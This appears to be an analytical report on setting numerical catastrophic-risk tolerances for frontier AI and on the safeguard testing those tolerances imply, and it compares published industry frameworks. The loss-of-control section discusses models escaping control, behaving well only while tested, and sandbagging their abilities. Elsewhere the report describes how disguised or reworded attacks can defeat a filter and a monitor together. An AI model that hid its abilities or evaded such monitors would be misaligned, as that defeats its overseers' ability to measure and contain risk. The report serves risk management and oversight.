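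Raman and colleagues leave the figures blank in their sample thresholds, one of which concerns misinformation that reaches "x%" more people, with engagement above "y%". They would like thresholds to include an explicit tolerance and a likelihood, but think estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. In the meantime, they recommend cautious thresholds based on what a model can do. If the developer will publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), they suggest setting the threshold well below human expert level, perhaps halfway. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the industry also mostly defines acceptable risk by capabilities.

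A board that wants a number could borrow one from another industry, but these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators often limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators also set much stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, and divides that probability by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion. Under this rule, the engineer's best estimate would be at least 20,000 times too high.

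It could instead weigh the model's benefits against its harm. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary, since AI may have benefits unlike those of any other industry, but they warn that a company's revenue is a poor measure of benefits such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues, however, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. Neither approach gives a board a ready-made figure.

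### Are the estimates too uncertain?

The main objection to a number is false precision. An estimate of 1 in 50,000 looks like a measurement, but much of it is expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on such estimates alone and point out that there are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

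The objection is strong against treating an estimate as exact, but weaker against stating a tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, and the board can make it before anyone knows how large the risk is. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty, because if the engineer's colleagues can't tell 1 in a million from 1 in 5,000, they can't reliably tell "very low" from "low" either.

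Stating the risk as a number can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to estimate. Raman and colleagues warn that a company that relied only on probabilistic risk assessment might neglect dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. The board would need other rules for those dangers, and the rule of conduct about known breaches could be one.

### Could the company adjust the estimates?

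A numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The engineer's colleagues could lower their highest figure from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 by assuming that a quarter as many groups would attempt an attack. The release would then pass, and the assumption might look reasonable.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also break the threat pathway into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological weapon, one person might estimate how much the model helps with forming a plan, another with acquiring the material, and others with growing, preparing and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily skew the final estimate. But the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so small biases can compound. If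 all five assessors put their step at half its true probability, the final estimate would be 32 times too low.

Words are no harder to manipulate than numbers, and manipulating them leaves less evidence. An outsider can challenge a numerical estimate's assumption about the number of groups, but would find it much harder to show that someone should have written "moderate" instead of "low".

### Would a number create legal trouble?

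A company's lawyers might advise against writing down that it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing thousands of people, because after a disaster the victims' lawyers would read that sentence to a jury. The fear has some basis. Around 2000, the legal scholar W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The jurors tended to punish the company for doing the analysis, even when it had placed a high value on a life.

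Stating no limit also carries legal risks. Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. A court could ask what limit a company with that knowledge had set, and having set none could count against it. A written tolerance would help the company most if it could show that it had stayed within it, and hurt most if it had exceeded it. A limit set by a regulator might protect the company better, since the company would not have chosen how many deaths to risk. How courts would treat such a number for AI is uncertain.

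### May a private board decide this at all?

The directors would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in aviation. Raman and colleagues also say that industry can't be left to set it alone, partly because the same damage hurts some people more than others. A rich country might be able to afford to repair its infrastructure after an attack that would be a catastrophe for a poor one. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

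Boards already make this decision, because a developer accepts some risk on the public's behalf every time it releases a powerful model. Refusing to name a figure only makes the choice harder to see. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to state and document a tolerance until regulators act. They also want companies to consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where possible, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

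That reply supports publishing a number, but it doesn't establish the board's right to choose one. People who learn that a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe can object, but they can't vote the directors out, and most can't escape the risk by avoiding the product. A national regulator would have more authority, but not over everyone affected. Koessler and colleagues note that developers sell their services worldwide and that the harm could occur anywhere, so a tolerance set by the US government would also apply to people who can't vote in US elections.

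## How could a numerical risk appetite be broken down into limits for an AI model?

Suppose a developer's board accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the company's AI models cause an event killing 1,000 or more people. Every number in this example is illustrative. The limit covers only risk the company adds, so an attack that would have succeeded without its models doesn't count.

### Dividing the appetite among threats

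The board splits its 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, between three threats and keeps a reserve.

| Threat | Share | Chance per year | In a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 40% | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| Cyberattack | 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 30% | about 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| Reserve | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it. The reserve is for threat pathways that nobody has modelled.

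No formula produces these shares, so a board might start from its best guess at the current size of each risk, then adjust for the cost of reducing it. If the company can halve its cyber risk cheaply, it makes sense to give cyberattacks a smaller share and add the difference to the share of a threat that is harder to reduce. The board also has to decide which threat an overlapping case counts toward. For example, a thief might break into the company's network, steal a model and use it to plan a biological attack. Unless the board assigns that case to either the cyber team or the biological team, both may leave it out.

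### How much may the safeguards let through?

The team responsible for biological misuse has 40 in a million to work with. It assumes that people who would use the model make two serious attempts a year to kill at least 1,000 others. It also assumes that the model, without safeguards, would add 1 percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, for instance by raising it from 1% to 2%. Over a year the unprotected model would therefore add about 2%, or 20,000 in a million. That is 500 times the tolerance, so the safeguards may let the model help in only 1 attempt out of 500:

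40 in a million ÷ (2 attempts × 1%) = 0.2%

The same equation gives the capability level below which the model needs no safeguards against this threat. At that level, the model without safeguards would add 20 in a million (0.002 percentage points) to each attempt's chance of success.

Nobody could measure such a small effect directly. Suppose volunteers who couldn't do the task alone tried a harmless version of it with the model's help. About 150,000 would have to try, and all of them fail, before the developer could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 1 in 50,000. The developer would instead need a substitute, such as a maximum score on a test of laboratory knowledge, set low enough that a model scoring below it almost certainly gives no useful help. Koessler and colleagues likewise want companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds and to use the tolerance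 to help set them.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, describe this approach in general terms. They start from a few detailed scenarios and ask how much of the wider danger these represent. A developer would scale its tolerance down to those scenarios, calculate how much protection it needs, and measure whether its safeguards provide that much. The example here simplifies this by letting two attempts a year represent all biological misuse.

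### How many tests would show that the safeguards are good enough?

With only two real attempts a year, the team can't learn from experience whether its safeguards let through 0.2% or 2% of attempts, so it has to ask testers to play the attackers.

If the safeguards let through exactly 0.2% of attempts, they would block any one attempt with a probability of 99.8%, and *n* independent attempts in a row with a probability of 0.998 to the power *n*. This second probability falls to 5% when *n* reaches 1,497. So if testers make about 1,500 independent attempts and the safeguards block them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the safeguards meet the limit. As a rule of thumb, the number of attempts needed, all of them blocked, is 3 divided by the limit.

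If the testers succeed once, the number of attempts required rises to about 2,370. Even good safeguards will often let one attempt through. If the true success rate were 0.1%, half of what the limit allows, the safeguards would have only a 22% chance of blocking all 1,500 attempts. To have a 90% chance, they would have to let through no more than about 1 attempt in 14,000.

The hardest part of the requirement is making the attempts independent. Testers could easily produce 1,500 attempts by writing 100 versions of each of 15 tricks for deceiving the model. If the safeguards recognise one version of a trick, they will probably recognise most of the others, so the attempts provide much closer to 15 tests' worth of evidence than 1,500. Fifteen tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 18%.

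Each test must also represent a whole attempt, because an attacker who gets no answer can ask again. Suppose a filter misses 2% of dangerous questions and an attacker tries 100 different wordings. If each wording has the same independent chance of getting through, he has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the filter. To stay within 0.2% per attempt, the filter could miss only about 1 question in 50,000. If the company kept the 2% filter but closed his account after five blocked questions, his chance would fall to about 10%, provided he couldn't open another.

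### Two layers that fail together

Suppose the team builds two layers of protection: a filter that checks what users ask and a monitor that checks what the model answers. Each fails in 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of attempts, slightly above the limit of 0.2%. The added risk is then 50 in a million instead of the 40 allowed. The design would pass if the board gave the team its whole reserve of 10 in a million, and a team under pressure to meet a launch date might well ask for that.

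The added risk is much higher if the filter and the monitor share a weakness. If an attacker disguises a question as a problem about an imaginary organism, the filter may miss it, and the monitor may then miss the answer because it is disguised in the same way. If the monitor fails in 20% of the cases where the filter has failed, both fail in 5% × 20% = 1% of attempts, five times the limit. The added risk is then 200 in a million, twice the board's appetite for all threats combined.

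Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because the monitor could still fail in 5% of attempts overall. The team needs to know how often the monitor fails on attacks that have already beaten the filter. That rate can be at most 4%, since 5% × 4% = 0.2%. If testers collected 74 independent attacks that beat the filter and the monitor stopped all of them, the team could be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 4%. This would meet the 0.2% limit, assuming the 5% figure for the filter is right. With a filter that fails 5% of the time, finding 74 such attacks takes almost 1,500 attempts, so the method saves work only for a developer that already has a collection of them.

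Some failures defeat every layer at once. Someone who steals the model, for example, can run it without the filter or the monitor. If 1 in 500 attempts used a stolen copy, theft alone would use up the allowance.

Statisticians can model such dependence with tools such as the copula, a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together while leaving each one's own probabilities unchanged. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists copulas among the methods available for AI. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. It explains that modellers do this because five parameters have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45, and a modeller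 with little data may add more uncertainty by guessing at the correlations than by leaving them out. For a safeguard, though, the developer can run the test instead of guessing.

### What if an input is wrong by a factor of ten?

| Change to the example | Attempts the safeguards may let through | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 20 attempts a year | 0.02% | 15,000 |
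| 1 attempt every five years | 2% | 150 |
| Model adds 10 percentage points | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Model adds 0.1 percentage points | 2% | 150 |
| Board accepts 1 in 1,000 per year | 2% | 150 |
| Board accepts 1 in 100,000 per year | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Biological misuse gets 4% of the appetite | 0.02% | 15,000 |

The share for biological misuse can't grow tenfold, but if it took the entire risk appetite, the safeguards could let through 0.5%. The statistical confidence matters far less than the other inputs, since cutting the chance of wrongly passing the safeguards from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of tests only to about 2,650.

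Errors in the same direction compound. If the team has underestimated both the number of attempts and the help the model gives by a factor of ten, its safeguards can let through at most 1 attempt in 50,000, and checking that would take about 150,000 tests. If it has overestimated both by the same factor, the safeguards can let through up to 20% of attempts, and 14 tests are enough. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much about attacks that have hardly ever happened.

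The board chooses the appetite and the shares, but the team has to estimate the number of attempts and how much the model helps. These two estimates may not be independent, because a model that makes success more likely may also persuade more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts from two to four and each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the yearly total would go from 2% to 8%. The model would have added 6 percentage points, three times the 2 points the team assumed.

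### Limits that staff can check

Engineers and managers don't need to repeat any of this. The team could give them these operational limits:

- Release criterion: the company releases a model only if it scores below the capability threshold, or if testers from outside the team have made 1,500 independent attempts against the final version without success.
- Safeguard requirement: the safeguards together let through at most 1 attempt in 500, and the monitor misses at most 4% of the attacks that beat the filter.
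- Stop condition: if someone finds a reliable way past all the safeguards and other people can copy it, the company blocks it within 12 hours or withdraws the model.

The 12 hours also come from the tolerance. While such a method works, the model is in effect unprotected and adds risk at a rate of 2% a year, which would use up a year's tolerance of 40 in a million in 1/500 of a year, or about 17 and a half hours. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every attacker hears of the method at once. But it also leaves no tolerance for the rest of the year, so a 12-hour gap stays within the tolerance only if the company's safeguards normally let through much less than 0.2%. A second 12-hour gap in the same year would exceed the tolerance.

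The company should also check whether its assumption of two attempts a year still holds. If attempts arrive at random at that average rate, fewer than 2 years in 100 will have six or more. A sixth confirmed attempt within a year would therefore be a good reason to suspend new access and recalculate. The count will always be incomplete, since it includes only the attempts that monitoring detects.

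### Several models and several developers

The tolerance of 40 in a million covers all of the company's models together. If the company offers four models and allows each one 40 in a million, it accepts 160 in a million from biological misuse alone, which is more than its entire risk appetite. Dividing the tolerance equally gives each model 10 in a million. If each model faces two attempts a year, its safeguards can let through at most 0.05% of them, and the number of failure-free tests required rises to about 6,000 per model.

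That may be stricter than necessary, depending on how attackers behave. If there are only two attempts a year across all four models and each attacker uses one model, each model can keep the original limit of 0.2%. But an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. If each model lets through 0.2% of attempts and the models fail independently, an attacker who tries all four has about a 0.8% chance of getting through. A cautious developer would plan for that, and would also have a reason to retire old models, because even a model with few customers takes up part of the tolerance.

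The company's limit also doesn't cover the risk from its competitors. If ten developers each ran a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for ten years, all would stay within the same limit, but the chance of at least one event killing 1,000 people or more would be just under 1%, assuming the risks are independent.

To keep the whole industry's risk at 1 in 10,000 per year, each of the ten developers would have to accept no more than 1 in 100,000. The safeguard limit in the example would then be 0.02%, and testing it would take about 15,000 tests. No single developer can arrange this, because it doesn't know how many others there will be or how much risk they will take. The 1% figure for the industry over a decade could also be too high, since the same attackers may account for part of the risk at several companies. Still, a board that is comfortable with 1 in 10,000 per year for its own company should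 ask whether it would accept 1% for the industry over a decade.

### Published models of AI risk

The example's estimates of attempts and of the model's help were invented, but since 2025 a few researchers have tried to produce such figures from evidence.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one narrow pathway, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He used six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

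Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers produce workable plans. He estimated that, without safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

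As a rough check on the example, Righetti's central estimates imply that AI adds about 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, compared with 2 in the example. With a tolerance of 40 in a million, safeguards could let through about 0.5% of that risk, or 0.8% using the reviewers' medians. If AI added 10 percentage points, which Righetti's range doesn't exclude, the limit would be 0.04%. Righetti's central estimate is close to the example's figure partly by luck, because the components are very different. His figures imply roughly one capable attempt every 20 years once AI is helping, each with about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, whereas the example has two attempts a year that mostly fail.

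A weakness of the board's tolerance for events killing "1,000 people or more" is that it treats an attack that kills 1,000 the same as such an epidemic, for which his central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. The board could add a stricter tolerance for larger events. If it tightened the limit as steeply as the Dutch nuclear rule does, it would accept an annual probability of only 1 in 10 billion for an event that kills a million people.

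Some researchers ask experts for the overall probability instead of building it up from parts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

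The institute also asked the experts how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if models were also protected against users who try to trick them and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Those measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, while the board in the example needs its safeguards to remove 99.8%. The remaining 0.1 percentage points are 25 times the example's tolerance for biological misuse, even though the experts were considering a far deadlier event. Their estimate covers the whole world, not one company, and a difference between two medians is a crude measure. But it suggests that meeting a tolerance of 1 in 25,000 would require safeguards to reduce risk by much more than these experts expected.

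SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks, each covering a different kind of attacker and target. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate each factor without AI, using incident data and case studies, then estimate how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. A computer simulation draws thousands of values from experts' ranges for these factors and combines them into a distribution of yearly losses.

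Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Each gave estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert estimated a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

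For the other scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts. In the scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the increase implied by the simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues also see a problem with using estimates from the same kind of system whose danger they are meant to measure.

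In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected losses. In the other two, expected losses appeared to fall, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer with the risk appetite in the example also couldn't use them directly, because they are in dollars and the board's limit is in deaths.

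These models are hard to check because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes they try to predict have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, since each covers a few of a very large number of scenarios. A lower bound can help a developer find the weakest step in an attack, but it can't show that the company is within its tolerance. The board's 10% reserve is meant to cover the missing scenarios, but the board can't calculate whether 10% is enough.

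Some parts of the models can be checked. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study in which forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together. They thought that a future trial showing a fivefold improvement from AI would mean only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. In their view, a team would overstate the danger if it treated a fivefold gain in laboratory skill as a fivefold gain in the attacker's chance of success in the example.

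### Loss of control

The board gave 30 in a million to loss of control, but the method that worked for misuse does not work here. The team could count misuse attempts because each one begins with a person, whereas a model that acts against its developer's intentions might do so during any task. If the company's models carry out a billion tasks a year, dividing 30 in a million among them gives a permitted chance of about 1 in 33 trillion per task. Showing that directly would take about 100 trillion failure-free tests.

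Even that many tests would prove little, because the calculation assumes that the safeguards and the model behave the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. It might also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that if developers underestimate their models' abilities for any reason, every estimate that depends on those abilities will be too low, and this uncertainty could outweigh all the others. Copies of the same model also share the same faults, so good behaviour from a million copies does not count as a million independent pieces of evidence.

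Loss of control also has no starting figure. For cyberattacks, SaferAI could estimate the losses without AI and then how much AI adds. But without AI there is no risk of losing control of it, and no AI system has ever escaped human control with catastrophic results. Cybersecurity researchers also have an agreed catalogue of the steps attackers take, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

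A developer can still calculate part of the risk by assuming the worst about the model. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance per year that a model seriously tries to escape its control, and a 1 in 10 chance that a successful escape kills at least 1,000 people. The developer can then allow its controls to fail in at most 3% of such attempts. It could test this with about 100 independent trials in which people, or models instructed to escape, try to defeat the controls.

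Trials can check whether the controls stay within the 3% failure limit, but that limit depends on the 1% figure, which no data supports. If that figure were 10%, the controls could fail only 0.3% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, they could fail 30% of the time. The trials are also informative only if the testers are at least as resourceful as the model they stand in for, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

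Jackson and colleagues report that Touzet and colleagues favour deterministic guarantees for events that nobody should accept at all, and probabilities for the wider range of risks. Examples in that spirit are OpenAI's rule against live internet access during training, or a requirement that a person approve any change to the monitoring system. Engineers can check both rules without knowing the probability of an escape, but the board can't tell from them how much of its risk appetite has been used, whether 3 in a million or 3,000 in a million.

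## How much risk do published capability thresholds accept without saying so?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published capability thresholds, but none of the policies compared here includes a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. A reader can still estimate the risk each policy permits by working backwards through the cascade.

### Reading a tolerance out of a policy

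The reader needs to note four things:

1. The harm that the policy names. If it leaves a harm out, the company has set no limit on it there.
2. The ability that triggers action.
3. The safeguards that the company must then have in place.
4. What the company may do with a model just below the trigger.

In practice, a company tolerates the risk of whatever its policy still allows. The policy allows it to release a model just below the capability threshold without safeguards and a model above the threshold with them, so its implied tolerance is at least the larger of those two risks.

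In the earlier example, people make two serious attempts a year to kill at least 1,000 others. Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a model "significantly helps" such people, and the company takes that to mean adding 1 percentage point to an attempt's chance of success. The policy then allows it to sell, without safeguards, a model that adds 0.9 points. That model adds a risk of 1.8% a year, or 18,000 in a million. A model that adds 1 point needs safeguards, and if those stop 99% of attempts, it adds only 200 in a million. The weaker model therefore adds 90 times as much risk, and the risk the policy implicitly accepts is 450 times the 40 in a million that the board in the example allowed for biological misuse.

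The estimate is only as reliable as the reader's guesses about attackers. It also describes what the company is allowed to do, and a company may well protect its weaker models even when it is not required to.

The first version of Anthropic's policy shows why the method is needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version set out the safeguards required at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It gave no figure for "acceptable", so in practice the word meant whatever risk those safeguards left. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that, across the industry, developers without an explicit tolerance define acceptable risk through their choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine.

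### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's published thresholds date from April 2025. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but it still used the Critical level on September 1, when it first applied that level to a model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known weapon. A novice is anyone with basic relevant training, and "counterfactual" means compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Without those safeguards, it may still release a model that gives novices some help, as long as the help is not "meaningful". It may also release one that helps experts make known weapons but gives novices little help, because the Critical level counts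 help to experts only when they could develop a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI rates a model High for AI research if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a High rating in this category triggers only security controls. A model can become Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A model that made progress four times as fast as in 2024 could therefore remain at High, unless it met the other definition of Critical, a superhuman research scientist. That ability alone would require OpenAI only to protect the model against theft.

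The framework also leaves some harms out. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies and listed dangers for which it was still developing threat models and tests, including nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, and models that undermine safeguards. The blogger Zvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. His objection is serious under the method used here, because the framework sets no limit on a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure.

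### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

For known types of weapon, Anthropic's threshold is reached when a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic then commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as its present ones. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Because the threshold and the recommended target both use "significantly", they allow a model to add any risk short of "significant", without safeguards below the threshold and with them above it.

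The threshold for new types of weapon is easier to check. It applies when a team with millions of dollars could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Just below this threshold, a model may do much of the specialist's work as long as the team still has to recruit the specialist. An evaluator could at least test whether a realistic team still needs the specialist.

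Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has one, and designated its model Astra Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's table would not require new safeguards for a model with the same ability unless the model also crossed one of the table's thresholds. Anthropic's limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview went further than this policy requires.

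The misalignment threshold comes closest to a statement of risk. It applies when a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't say how much higher the odds must be.

A reader can also infer a tolerance from the risks Anthropic has decided to run. Its August 2026 Risk Report calls severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 5% × 40% = 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the remaining risk is 0.04%, fifty times lower. Both results are probably too high, because the report also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and a misaligned model might never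 attempt anything catastrophic. Anthropic kept using the models, so it accepted some risk in or below this range, but the public can't tell from its wording how much.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and other developers revise theirs too. The following definitions from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025, so the companies may have replaced some of them.

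The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this threshold is worded as a limit on risk. But Google doesn't say how much expected harm it means, so a team can't apply the threshold directly.

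Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the process in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Meta writes a threat scenario, identifies the abilities essential to it, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology", and rates each model Moderate, High or Critical, taking into account how it plans to release the model. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta does not release a High model and stops developing a Critical one. It may release a Moderate model, and it rates a model Moderate if the model gives no "significant uplift" towards any scenario. Meta also counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not achieve with existing tools. Read literally, this could exclude an attack that a few experts can already carry out, even if the model let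 thousands more people attempt it.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it focused on requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. For loss of control, it required the system to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

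The table compares the five policies with the five steps of the cascade.

| Policy | 1. Risk appetite | 2. Tolerance for each harm | 3. Shares for threats | 4. Operational limits | 5. Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Implies | States severity, omits probability | Omits | States in words | States |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | States in words for the industry, implies for itself | States severity for one threat, omits probability | Omits | States in words, with a number for AI research | States new safeguards, and a halt only in cases that depend on competitors |
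| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Implies | Omits figures for severity and probability | Omits | States in words | States, partly depending on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Implies | Omits figures for severity and probability | Omits | States in words | States |
| xAI, August 2025 | Implies | States severity, omits probability | Omits | States as answer rates | Implies that it will not deploy |

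None of the five policies divides an overall risk tolerance among threats, which a developer can't do until it has chosen one. Without those shares, nobody can calculate whether a limit is strict enough. The companies have instead set their limits by judgement, and most don't explain how a different judgement would have changed those limits.

### Do the published numbers measure risk?

xAI's answer rate measures how well a safeguard works on a list of questions. To turn it into a risk, a reader would need to know how many people attack, how often they try again and how much an answer helps them. By the same calculation as for the filter in the worked example, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI's limit is 2,500 times looser than the 1 in 50,000 that the example allowed, although it could be adequate if the model knows little that is dangerous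 or if xAI quickly closes attackers' accounts.

The MASK limit is even further from being a measure of risk. A model can be dishonest in 49% of the test's cases and still pass. Nobody has shown how this rate relates to the chance that people lose control of a model, and a model could behave honestly on MASK because it recognises the test.

The number in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which counts only if automation could plausibly account for much of it. Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the old rate would bring in two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, the combined gain was ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models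 without significant help from AI.

This number is a proxy for the danger that models improve faster than people can make them safe. A doubling might be tolerable if safety research sped up just as much, and a smaller acceleration could be dangerous if models had already learned to deceive their testers.

Anthropic changed the definition in July 2026 to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, for example because computing power was growing more slowly, and AI brought it back to the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the number only loosely tracks what AI systems can do.

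Even the proxy is hard to measure. Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit factors both above and below the threshold of 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by mid-July.

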